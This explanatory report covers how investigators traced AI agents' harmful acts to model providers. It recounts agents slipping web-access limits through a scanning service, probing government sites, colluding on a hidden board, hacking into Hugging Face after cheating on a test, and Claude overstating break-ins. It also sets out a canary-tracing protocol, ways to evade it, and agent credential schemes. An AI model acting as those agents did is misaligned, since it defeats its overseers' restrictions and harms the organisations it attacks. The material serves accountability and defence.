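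Cable and colleagues, several of them at the AI research organisation Transluce, looked for connections beyond names. On 23 September they released records of about 30,000 scans by urlquery, a security service that opens a submitted link and keeps a report of what happened. Agents had apparently used the service to get around limits on their web access. On three occasions, agents that had failed to retrieve information by ordinary means tried to break into the site that held it.

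| Date in 2026 | Target | Tied to the agents OpenAI had confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library | No |
| 28 May | Data USA, a source of US public statistics | Yes |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) | Yes |

Cable and colleagues based the two links on shared targets, tactics and timing. Timing can't have contributed much. All three attempts fell between the wiki agents' first successful post and the day those agents stopped, so the dates alone would have linked the New Mexico attempt to them as well. Shared tactics are better evidence if the tactic is unusual, though unrelated agents running on the same model may still arrive at it independently.

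A shared target is most persuasive when it is very specific. On 21 June an account called ResearchHelperY asked on DseWiki for AIHW's prescription figures for local areas in Victoria, Australia (post reproduced in Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). Few unrelated people would have been looking for such data in the same two days that an agent tried to break into AIHW's data pages. Agents on the wiki also exchanged answers from Data USA, but interest in that site is less distinctive because it covers so many subjects. The AIHW link therefore looks stronger, although Cable and colleagues describe both as direct.

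They also rated the events on their timeline as higher or moderate confidence, depending on the period. They are fairly confident that agents were using urlquery in this way by 6 March, when one tried several methods in turn to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. Its last method reappears in thousands of requests from mid-April, many of them aimed at the same sources as the wiki agents' questions. For November 2025 they have only bursts of simpler requests for theme-park statistics and Thai government data, and they are less sure that the same agents were responsible. A person with a short script could have made those requests, so the November date needs more evidence.

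On the day Cable and colleagues published, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. This supports the AIHW link, although Cable and colleagues say only that the announcement probably overlaps with the incident they found. It isn't evidence for or against the link to Data USA.

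They found no sign that any of the three break-in attempts had succeeded. But urlquery also allows private scans, which the public can't see, so a successful attempt might have left no public record. Majid and colleagues, of the company Asymmetric Security, reached a similar limit on 1 October after 48 hours of work with public data. They found that agents had obtained data from AIHW's pre-production system, a version of a site that its owners use before release. As far as they know, that data was already public. They also found probes of other organisations' sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, and Majid and colleagues conclude that public information can't rule out access to sensitive data.

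Investigations that build on earlier attributions can also accumulate errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 90% chance that the agents on urlquery were the same as those on the wiki and, if they were, a 90% chance that they also probed a third site. The chance that both are true is 81%, and it falls with each further uncertain step. A newspaper that attributes the last step to "OpenAI's agents" presents that attribution as being as certain as the first, which OpenAI has admitted.

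### How Hugging Face and OpenAI joined their records

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. It had a much fuller record than the wiki's moderator did, and concluded from more than 17,000 events in the intruder's action log that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it didn't know which model powered the agents. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards defeated, or an open one the attacker had downloaded. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement.

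OpenAI had records of the same agents but didn't know they had attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a security alert on 27 June had already led its responders to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Agents taking the test were using an internal server as a message board, and the responders advised that the test could continue. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert two days later led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, but they still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

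On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an account at another company, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. The overlap suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident, but it wasn't conclusive, because the agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too.

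Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's internal server. An attacker could plant a hostname as a false flag, but planting both would require knowing the name of a server inside OpenAI and the account that OpenAI's agents were secretly using. The match was much stronger evidence than anything the wiki's researchers had. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the intrusion. It later contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, which Fortune (2026) reported was 23 pages long.

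OpenAI had the relevant logs throughout, but its investigators also needed something specific to look for, which Hugging Face had. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI might have treated the alert of 19 July as another test that had gone out of control. The moderator of DseWiki was in a worse position, with pages of strange text and no obvious company to contact. Even a victim with a known piece of text might not be able to get a model provider to search its logs for it.

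### How investigators inferred that no person had ordered the acts

Identifying OpenAI as the operator didn't show whether anyone there had told the agents to act as they did. In the wiki case, the researchers inferred that nobody had, mainly because the acts worked against the operator. OpenAI had apparently blocked the agents from writing to the web, but they wrote to it anyway. They also shared answers to OpenAI's questions, which made the exercise it was paying for less useful. Their activity ended a day after OpenAI employees began reading the pages.

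This argument is stronger than any that could be made from a single Moltbook post, which an operator could easily have prompted with a hidden instruction. It still doesn't rule out a hidden instruction. Someone at OpenAI could have told the agents to look for weaknesses in their restrictions as a security exercise, and the posts might have looked much the same. OpenAI described the episode as misalignment, meaning that the agents failed to follow human intentions. There is no particular reason to doubt that description, but it came from the company whose employees would have given the instruction.

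In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says that its test prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation, and that the company had reduced their tendency to refuse. The intended targets were inside the test. If nobody ordered or approved the attack on Hugging Face, it was autonomous, even though OpenAI's staff had set a task that made an attack more likely.

OpenAI's internal records give much more direct evidence of what prompted the agents' actions than Hugging Face's logs could, because they include the agents' chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that was considering whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." The agent paused, and another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute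 deadline. Hugging Face couldn't have learned from the commands that reached its servers that the push to continue came from another agent.

The records also change the apparent motive. Hugging Face saw someone stealing credentials and private data. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating, but kept attacking because they believed that the test also checked how they had found the answer, which it didn't in OpenAI's version.

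An agent's chain of thought, like its later explanations, doesn't prove what a person asked for. The agents' instructions and the test settings are better evidence. Still, the agents' messages are difficult to reconcile with a secret order. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate. Redwood Research, which investigated alongside METR, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on their board in under a week. It quotes an agent that wrote, on discovering the board, "We've found other agents!" An agent ordered to coordinate would have had little reason to be surprised. A hidden instruction to attack Hugging Face would also have to be missing from the records of the roughly 700 agents that took part.

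That argument depends on the records being complete, and OpenAI supplied them. METR noted gaps in what it had received, and OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts on 15 and 16 August. OpenAI also set the terms of the review, which covered roughly the week of the attack and therefore excluded the wiki. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate for continued access. None of this suggests that OpenAI hid an order, but the best evidence that there was no order came from OpenAI itself, which had the most reason to deny one.

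In the wiki case, the researchers had only what the agents wrote, and collusion.wiki acknowledges that chain-of-thought records would show much more about the agents' motives. OpenAI's records could also show whether the exercise was training or a test, and whether an employee ended it on 22 June.

Training might explain how so many agents found the same obscure site. Willison suggests that it may have reinforced the use of the wiki, so that later agents had already learned to go there. Cable and colleagues think that agents may have learned to misuse urlquery over one or more training runs, but say their evidence doesn't prove it. If either is right, how OpenAI trained the models is part of the cause, and an investigator who looked only at a task's instructions would miss it.

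## Tracing an agent through its model provider

The victim of an agent's act can record exactly when it happened but can't see which account at the model provider was behind it. The provider can, but may not know about the harm. OpenAI and Hugging Face could combine their records in July only because both companies recognised the same traces.

In 2026, researchers proposed a way to create such a link deliberately. An investigator puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, into something the agent is about to read. The provider then searches its logs for the session (one run of the agent, such as a single conversation) that received the canary.

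The signal has to go into the agent's input because a watermark on its output doesn't identify the customer. Some developers can watermark a model's text by slightly favouring certain words, creating a pattern that a detector can later recognise. The watermark shows which model wrote the text, but many accounts may use that model. Only the provider can connect a session to an account, so the investigator has to be able to describe something the provider can search for.

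### How the protocol works

Suppose an agent is running romance scams by text message and one of its targets has gone to the police. With the target's permission, an investigator takes over the conversation.

1. The investigator writes a reply containing the canary and sends it. The agent has to read the reply to keep the scam going, so the canary enters the model's input.
2. The investigator records when the agent received the message and allows a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
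3. The investigator asks each participating provider to search the sessions that were active in that window. The request includes the canary and a threshold for what counts as a match.
4. The provider runs the search on its own systems and ranks the matching sessions. It can warn or suspend the account holder itself, or give the result to the investigator for legal proceedings.

The narrow window keeps the search manageable, because the provider has to check only the sessions active at that time instead of its entire log. It also excludes most of the unrelated sessions that might match by chance.

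An agent that breaks into servers may not accept messages from anyone. The investigator must then guess where it will go next and leave the canary there, for example in a file that raises an alert when opened. This is feasible if the agent keeps returning to one site or is working through a company's machines in order. It is much harder if the investigator knows only that the agent tends to attack hospitals. If the guess is wrong, the agent usually never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

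Sometimes the victim has already planted a canary by accident, since any passage works if it is long enough to be unique among the sessions in the window. Scott Shambaugh's comment rejecting MJ Rathbun's code might have worked, because the agent presumably read it before writing its attack. But the comment was public, so any other program that read the page at that time would also have matched. The operator also used several providers, so investigators would have had to ask all of them.

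### Exact text and meaning

The simplest canary is a piece of text, such as a random reference number or an unusual filename, that the provider can find by searching for an exact match. A long random code is almost certain to be unique, so one match is enough.

A search for exact text can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. A voice agent's speech recognition may transcribe a reference number incorrectly. A browsing agent may leave the number out when it summarises a page, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with shorter versions.

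A canary can instead be a property that survives rewording, such as a caller's angry tone or a web page's resemblance to the site of a small local business. The provider uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise each property, to estimate whether it is present. Many innocent callers are angry, so a single property is not enough to identify anyone. The investigator therefore secretly picks k properties at random from a list of n and plants them all. A session matches if the provider finds at least m of those k.

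Suppose each property occurs by chance in 10% of sessions, independently of the others, and 100,000 sessions are active in the window. If the provider requires five out of five, an unrelated session matches with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the search should return about one false match. If it requires at least seven out of nine, the probability is:

36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.000003

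There are 36 ways to choose seven properties from nine, and 9 ways to choose eight. For 100,000 sessions, the calculation gives about 0.3 false matches.

The second rule also allows two misses. If the classifier has a 95% chance of finding each planted property (another invented figure), the five-out-of-five rule finds the right session 77% of the time, and the seven-out-of-nine rule finds it 99% of the time. Planting more properties can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once, as long as the properties are independent.

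### What the tests found

The designers tested the protocol on three kinds of agent. None of the tests used a provider's live logs.

The test for communication agents used 200,000 twelve-message conversations on everyday topics, all written by a language model. The canaries were 30 writing habits, which another prompt added to the human side of the conversation. The detector used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. About 180,000 conversations without canaries were used to measure false matches.

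For web agents, the researchers planted canaries in 10,000 real web pages and used about 200,000 others for comparison. The semantic canaries were characteristics of a page, such as looking like a news site or a hobbyist's site.

The cyber agent had up to 20 turns to break into each of 15 deliberately vulnerable websites and find a hidden string. Its canaries came from the same list as those in the web test. Only 150 unmarked sessions were available to measure false matches.

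The search for exact codes found every reference number that the designers put into a conversation and every random code from a website that reached the cyber agent's model. How many website codes reached the model depended on where they were placed. When a filter removed anything that looked like a tracking identifier, 90% of the codes in filenames survived, compared with 24% of those in the page's metadata tags. An agent usually needs the intact filename to open a file.

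The results for canaries carried by meaning, with five planted in each session, were more mixed.

| Agent | Matches required | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

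The cyber row is based on only 28 marked sessions, and the search found 27 of them when there was no evasion. In both the web and cyber tests, marked pages were longer than unmarked ones. A longer page contains more that could trigger the detector, so some detections may be due to length. The designers ran no controls with pages of equal length.

The false-match rates would be a serious problem at a busy provider. With 100,000 active sessions, a rate of 1.5% would put about 1,500 unrelated sessions on the list, and a rate of 10.6% would put 10,600. A stricter rule, requiring six of nine properties in conversations, reduced false matches to 0.20%, or 200 sessions in 100,000, but found only 79.0% of the marked conversations.

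The worked example gave much better numbers because it assumed that the properties were independent. In the cyber test, an unmarked session set off an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors, or 22.5%. If the detectors had gone off independently, an unmarked session would have matched seven out of seven about 0.003% of the time, but the measured rate was 1.8%, roughly 600 times higher. With 150 sessions, a few unusual pages could account for much of the difference, but it is also plausible that properties cluster, since a long page with many kinds of content will set off many detectors.

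An investigator who can reach the agent twice could plant a new secret set the second time. At a false-match rate of 0.20%, about 200 of 100,000 unrelated sessions would match in the first round, and on average 0.4 of those would match again by chance in the second. Clustering again makes the real number higher, because a customer whose ordinary traffic contains many of the properties may match both times. The investigator could also include a random code in the same message, which takes no extra effort and would catch any operator who wasn't filtering.

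### What evasion costs

An operator who expects canaries can filter every incoming message before the model sees it. This should take little effort when the canaries are exact codes. The filter can replace each identifier with a placeholder and restore the original when the agent needs to use it, so the provider's log never contains the code.

The filters in the cyber test were much clumsier. The agent found the hidden string in 46% of attempts with no filter, 27% with a filter that removed tracking identifiers, and 9% with a filter told to look for canaries. The last filter still let through 77% of the codes in filenames. An evader would do poorly with these filters, but the results mostly reflect the low quality of the filters.

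Canaries carried by meaning are supposed to ensure that evasion damages the agent, whatever filter the evader uses. The designers want a long list of properties that are about equally common and look ordinary in context, so that the evader can't tell which ones the investigator planted. They also want each property to carry information the agent needs, so that an evader who removes enough properties to be safe also removes much of what makes the agent useful.

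The search requires a match on six of the nine properties planted from the list of 30, so an evader can defeat it by erasing any four of those nine. An evader who didn't know which nine were planted but could perfectly erase 10 of the 30 would escape about 33% of the time. Erasing 15 would raise that to 79%, and certainty would require erasing 25.

The tests considered evaders with three levels of knowledge. An evader who knew nothing about the list had a model rephrase everything, which barely affected the web and cyber results. One who knew the list had the model change each listed property it found into a different one. This greatly reduced detection in conversations, where a writing habit may appear in just one message, but had little effect on web pages, which repeat their purpose in menus, headings and body text. Planting nine properties in conversations and requiring four of them for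 detection helped, but targeted rewriting still cut detection from 99.4% to 47%.

The rewriting damaged the messages the agents received. In a test with nine planted properties, it roughly doubled their length and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. In separate cyber tests, it reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% with six planted properties and from 31% to 9% with seven.

These results don't establish that the loss was unavoidable. The agent didn't need the cyber canaries for its task. The designers protected the forms, links and hidden fields that the agent needed to break in, and told the model that planted the canaries to put them outside those parts of the page. A filter that passed on only the forms, links and fields could therefore have removed most of the canaries with little effect on the agent's success. Success may have dropped because a small model is bad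 at rewriting web pages, rather than because the agent needed to know whether a page resembled a charity's site. In conversations, a better rewriter might likewise change someone's writing style without losing the names and numbers.

The success rates on the cyber tasks are also unstable. With five planted properties, the agent succeeded in 6 of 28 attempts without a filter and in 7 of 28 with targeted rewriting.

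The most informed evader knew the list and the matching rule, but not the secret selection, and dropped any session that contained enough of the listed properties. This prevented every match, but ordinary sessions contain the same properties, so the evader had to abandon 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 42.7% of unmarked cyber sessions at the strict settings the designers chose for each test.

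How much an attacker loses by dropping suspicious sessions depends on the crime. A spy who wants one company's files can't skip that company's pages, but a scammer who contacts strangers by the thousand may be content with the remaining 16%. Either could also send the suspicious sessions to a model on his own computer instead of dropping them. His only loss would then be the difference in quality between the two models.

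### What the protocol cannot reach

The designers exclude agents that run entirely on their operators' own hardware, although such agents aren't unusual. The cyber agent in the tests ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, a model anyone can download.

When an operator uses several hosted models, the investigator has to ask several providers, and learns nothing from any that don't take part. Splitting the work can also keep each provider's count below the threshold. If one provider receives five of nine planted properties and another receives four, neither reaches a threshold of six. This is less of a problem when the agent sends its whole history with every call, because the next provider then receives the earlier messages too.

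The protocol also works only if the agent is still active. If the agent has published one defamatory article and stopped, the investigator can no longer plant text for it to read, and has to hope that something it had already read was distinctive. The provider must also still have the input. Under the proposed design, it would store the data that the classifiers need only briefly, so a victim who took three weeks to reach the right police officer could be too late.

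When the search runs inside the provider, the investigator never sees unrelated customers' sessions. The provider still has to run classifiers over everyone active in the window and review the false matches, so customers aren't protected from the provider itself. If the list included 200 unrelated sessions, suspending every match would punish 200 customers who had done nothing. A match should therefore start an inquiry, and the designers say the threshold should depend on what the provider will do to the people it finds.

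The search could also be a powerful surveillance tool, because a canary reveals whose agent read something, whether or not the agent did any harm. An official could plant marked text on a site for dissidents, claim to be investigating a scam and ask which accounts had sent agents to read it. The designers recommend limiting requests to authorised parties, logging them for audit and reviewing them before anyone acts. These rules are sensible but depend on who does the authorising, and a provider that operates in many countries will receive requests from governments that disagree about what counts as a crime.

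A correct match identifies an account, not the person behind it. The account may belong to a company whose product thousands of people use, and that company would have to search its own logs to find the customer. The account may also be in a false name, or an outsider may have stolen its key. The provider can still examine the matching session, which may include both the operator's instructions and the text the agent read. This can help show whether someone ordered the act or hijacked the agent. Credentials issued in advance could make the search unnecessary for operators willing to use them, but scammers have no reason to do so.

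### Starting from the provider's own logs

A provider can also start from suspicious activity on an account and trace it to the victims. Anthropic did this in mid-September 2025, when it detected an espionage campaign by a group it named GTG-1002, which was using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed break-ins. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

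The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, that looked legitimate on their own. These deceptions would not have stopped a canary search, which looks for what the agent read and doesn't require the provider to recognise a request as harmful. Anthropic had to notice the pattern across many requests, which it did only after the campaign had begun.

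According to Anthropic, the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work independently, while people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. The company inferred this split from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, faster than anyone could type.

That is very good evidence of automation, but the percentages are harder to interpret because the report doesn't define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person's share of the time is between 1% and 14%. That share would be even smaller if measured by requests, but much larger if measured by important decisions, since people chose the targets, approved the move from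 scouting to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take.

The break-ins were human-directed, because a person approved each one. Many of the steps in between were autonomous, including the choice of which internal service to examine next, and all of the activity was malicious. A single figure for autonomy doesn't show this mixture, and someone who read only "80–90%" might think the operators had mostly been absent.

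Some of the human work could also be missing from Anthropic's logs. The company acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude, so time the operators spent planning, reading stolen files or using another company's model would not appear. The operators' own software also tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next, so some of what looks like the AI's independence may have been a program following steps that a person had written.

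The logs weren't a reliable record of what happened to the victims either. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A provider that relied on the model's statements would have counted too many break-ins, so it needed to confirm them with other evidence, most obviously the victims' records.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained to CyberScoop that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish such indicators so that other defenders can check for the same attack. Anthropic had expressed high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible,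 but its full report doesn't explain how it reached that conclusion, an omission that a consultant quoted by The Stack criticised.

The critics have a good case, although indicators such as the addresses of the attackers' servers would have settled only part of the argument. They might have let a company confirm that the same group had broken into its network, but they wouldn't have shown how much of the work Claude did. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that researchers disputed Anthropic's claim about this. Testing that claim requires the prompts, the times of the human approvals and the method of counting. Anthropic could have given these to an independent reviewer even if publishing them would have helped other attackers.

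Anthropic has since shown more of its evidence in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The radio station WDBO reports that it includes samples of malicious code and prompts. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

It is also unclear how much such monitoring misses. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. That figure leaves out any accounts it didn't catch. Searches that begin with a victim could help estimate how many a provider misses. If canaries traced 50 harmful agents to a provider and its monitoring had already flagged only 10 of them, the provider would have reason to think it was missing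 many similar agents.

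## Identity credentials for agents

If an agent carried proof of where it came from, victims wouldn't need to search a model provider's logs. An agent credential is a verifiable statement, usually a digital signature, of which agent is acting or whom it is acting for. The agent makes a signature by combining a message with a private key that only the key's holder should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but someone who has only the public key can't forge it. Credentials can show whose key or permission an agent used, but they are much less useful for showing whether anyone asked for what the agent did.

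### What an agent could carry

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed that each instance of an AI system should have its own identifier, as each aircraft does. An instance could be as small as one chat session. The identifier would link to information such as whom to contact if the system malfunctions. If two customers use the same shopping agent and one customer's agent floods a site with orders, an instance identifier would distinguish that agent from the other customer's, which the product's name could not do.

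It is harder to define a single agent than a single aircraft. An agent can start a copy of itself that runs for half a minute, or keep its name for weeks while its operator swaps the underlying model, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that people working on OAuth, a standard protocol for giving software limited access to an account, haven't always been precise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. An identifier for the software is too broad to find a culprit. A short-lived copy may no longer exist when an investigation begins, so its identifier helps only if the issuer has kept a record of who was running it.

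Delegation credentials show whom an agent is acting for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending OAuth and its companion OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "log in with Google" buttons. An agent would carry its own credential and proof that a particular user had authorised it. The paper also suggests translating a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that a computer can enforce.

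A personhood credential shows that there is a real person behind an account without identifying them. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then issues one. The holder can later prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. In the usual design, the site sees a pseudonym that stays the same on each visit but differs from the pseudonyms other sites see. The site can therefore limit how many agents one person registers, but can't identify that person by matching pseudonyms with another site.

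| Credential | What a valid one shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identifier | Which running agent an issuer registered | What prompted the agent to act |
| Signed web request | That the holder of a published key signed the request | Which customer was using the agent |
| Delegation token | Whose authority the agent has, for what and until when | Whether that person asked for this act |
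| Personhood credential | That an issuer once checked a real person | Who the person is, and whether someone else now uses the credential |

### How a site checks a signed request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September version of the protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is considering that version. Suppose Ana uses an AI travel agent built by a company called TravelCo, and the agent visits a hotel's website.

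1. TravelCo creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard location on its own web domain.
2. The agent signs a short message containing the hotel's domain, the address of TravelCo's directory, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. It sends its request to the hotel with three extra headers, lines of information that precede the content. One contains the signature, another lists what the signature covers, and the third gives TravelCo's address.
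4. The hotel's server fetches the public key from TravelCo's directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The server checks the signature with that key. If it is valid and hasn't expired, the server can record the visit under TravelCo's address, and can limit or block later visits from the same address.

The hotel and TravelCo don't need a prior agreement, and the signature still works if the agent moves to another IP address. A bot that only put TravelCo's name in its user-agent string would fail at the last step.

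The server can still attribute a request to the wrong company if it looks up stored keys only by their identifier. Suppose Ben publishes his own key at his own address and visits the hotel's site once, so that the server stores the key. He then signs another request with that key but gives TravelCo's address. The server finds Ben's key, confirms the signature and records TravelCo as the visitor. TravelCo can't detect this, because the server never contacts its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up each key by both its address and its identifier.

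A more serious problem for attribution is that the minimum signature covers the site and the time window but not the page the agent requested or any text it submitted. In one of the draft's examples, the signature stays valid for 11,111 seconds, just over three hours. Anyone who obtains a copy in that time can attach it to a different request to the same site, such as one that posts a message instead of reading a page. An agent can prevent this by also signing the request type, the page address and a digest of the content (a short code computed from the text), but all three are optional.

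So a forum that produces a valid minimal signature has shown only that someone with TravelCo's key signed a request to the forum at about that time, not that TravelCo's agent wrote the offending post. A dishonest forum could have taken the signature from a harmless visit and stored it next to a post it made up.

Even a signature that covers the whole request usually identifies only a company, because the company can use one directory for all its customers. The hotel would learn that the visitor was TravelCo's agent and would have to ask TravelCo which customer was using it. This is still much better than a canary search, because the victim knows which company to ask and can give it the exact request.

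### How authority passes from a person to a sub-agent

A delegation token can also name the customer. Suppose Ana asks her AI travel agent to find and book a room, and the agent starts a second agent to compare prices. An existing OAuth standard for exchanging tokens can record both delegations.

1. Ana signs in to her identity provider, the service that vouches for her to other sites, and allows the travel agent to search for rooms and book one within the next hour.
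2. The provider issues the travel agent a signed token that names Ana as the user and the travel agent as the actor.
3. The travel agent sends this token back with a credential for the price checker, and asks for a new token that allows searching only.
4. The provider checks both and issues a narrower token, which the price checker shows to the hotel's site.

The contents of that token might look like this:

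```json
{
  "iss": "anas-identity-provider",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "hotel-site",
  "scope": "rooms:search",
  "exp": 1796127000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "price-checker-7",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travel-agent-3"
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" field names the issuer, "sub" the person whose authority the agents are using, and "aud" the site that should accept the token. The expiry time, "exp", is given in seconds since the start of 1970. Here it is 12:10 UTC on 1 December 2026, ten minutes after the provider issued the token. The outer "act" identifies the agent now acting, and the nested one identifies the agent that passed on the authority. The hotel should refuse if the price checker tries to book a room, or if it searches at 12:11, after the token has expired.

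The hotel can verify that Ana's provider signed this record, but has to trust the provider about what happened before. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an early draft, argues that each step should only be able to narrow an agent's authority. With ordinary tokens, whether this holds often depends on the issuer's own policy. Nothing in the example proves that the travel agent was allowed to search for rooms, so a careless provider could give a sub-agent more authority than the agent that started it had. The hotel also needs a reason to trust Ana's provider, and two organisations whose agents are interacting for the first time usually have no agreement that establishes this trust.

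Some companies are already building on this scheme. Traefik Labs sells a gateway that sits between a company's agents and the services they use. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026), the gateway obtains credentials that name both the person and the agent. The company can then give an agent less access than the person it works for, whereas an agent that borrows its user's login can do everything the user can.

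The delegation chain breaks wherever a service doesn't use tokens like these. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who commented on a proposal for an IETF working group on auditing agents, asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a cookie or an API key. Many agents will face this problem because most websites are still designed for people who log in with passwords. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes one workaround, in which the password manager 1Password fills in a login for Claude after the user approves it with a biometric check. According to 1Password, Claude never sees the password, so a hidden instruction on a web page can't make it reveal the password to an attacker. But the website receives an ordinary login, which doesn't show that an agent is involved or what the user allowed it to do.

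### Where the standards stand

The IETF had not finished any standard specifically for agents by its meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. Web Bot Auth is probably the furthest along. An IETF working group adopted the draft that Meunier and Major had been developing on their own, and published the first version under the group's name in September. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, the group was supposed to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, so it is well behind schedule.

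The OAuth working group held online meetings in September and scheduled more for October. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) writes that the group was examining whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less direct human involvement. She cautions that the proposals vary in maturity and that discussing one doesn't make it a standard. The group also met in San Francisco with WIMSE, which works on identifying software that runs across several systems. They discussed the difference between software and its instances.

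Work on tracing a whole chain of agents is at an earlier stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on how to hold agents accountable when they act for users across many services. Thomas Fossati objected that the plan overlapped a good deal with the work of WIMSE, OAuth and others (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*). The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but AUDIT got a session in November.

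That session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to start a working group. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of what the group should cover and ruled out presentations of proposed solutions. AUDIT would also depend on other groups finishing their work. In a message to the OAuth group, signed Mirja and Henk, the organisers said they expected to rely on that group's standards for authorisation and delegation.

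The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also still collecting requirements. In a February 2026 concept paper, it proposed that companies treat agents as identifiable entities instead of letting them run anonymously under shared credentials. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* lists questions NIST put to industry, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to revoke its credentials.

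About 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, told a conference in the autumn that most respondents wanted to adapt existing standards, while others wanted to start afresh. NIST is starting with baseline requirements for identifying an agent, distinguishing it from a person and establishing that someone delegated authority to it. Investigators had to answer similar questions by inference in the Moltbook and wiki cases.

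The general aim is less disputed. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government institutes, published shared research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. A companion report on agents lists traceable identity as one of ten principles and divides the work among several parties. Model developers should supply verifiable information about the model and report major changes to it. Agent developers should build credentials that prove who authorised the agent and for what. The organisations that deploy agents should manage those credentials, and cloud companies should tie each one to the environment where the agent runs, so that a thief can't use it elsewhere.

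This division of labour is sensible, but websites need something more specific than a principle to check visitors against. The report also leaves organisations to decide what should happen to a credential when an agent keeps running after the user who authorised it has logged off. Agents with a heartbeat normally run this way, so the organisation's rule will determine whether an agent's actions next month still count as authorised.

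### How many agents identify themselves

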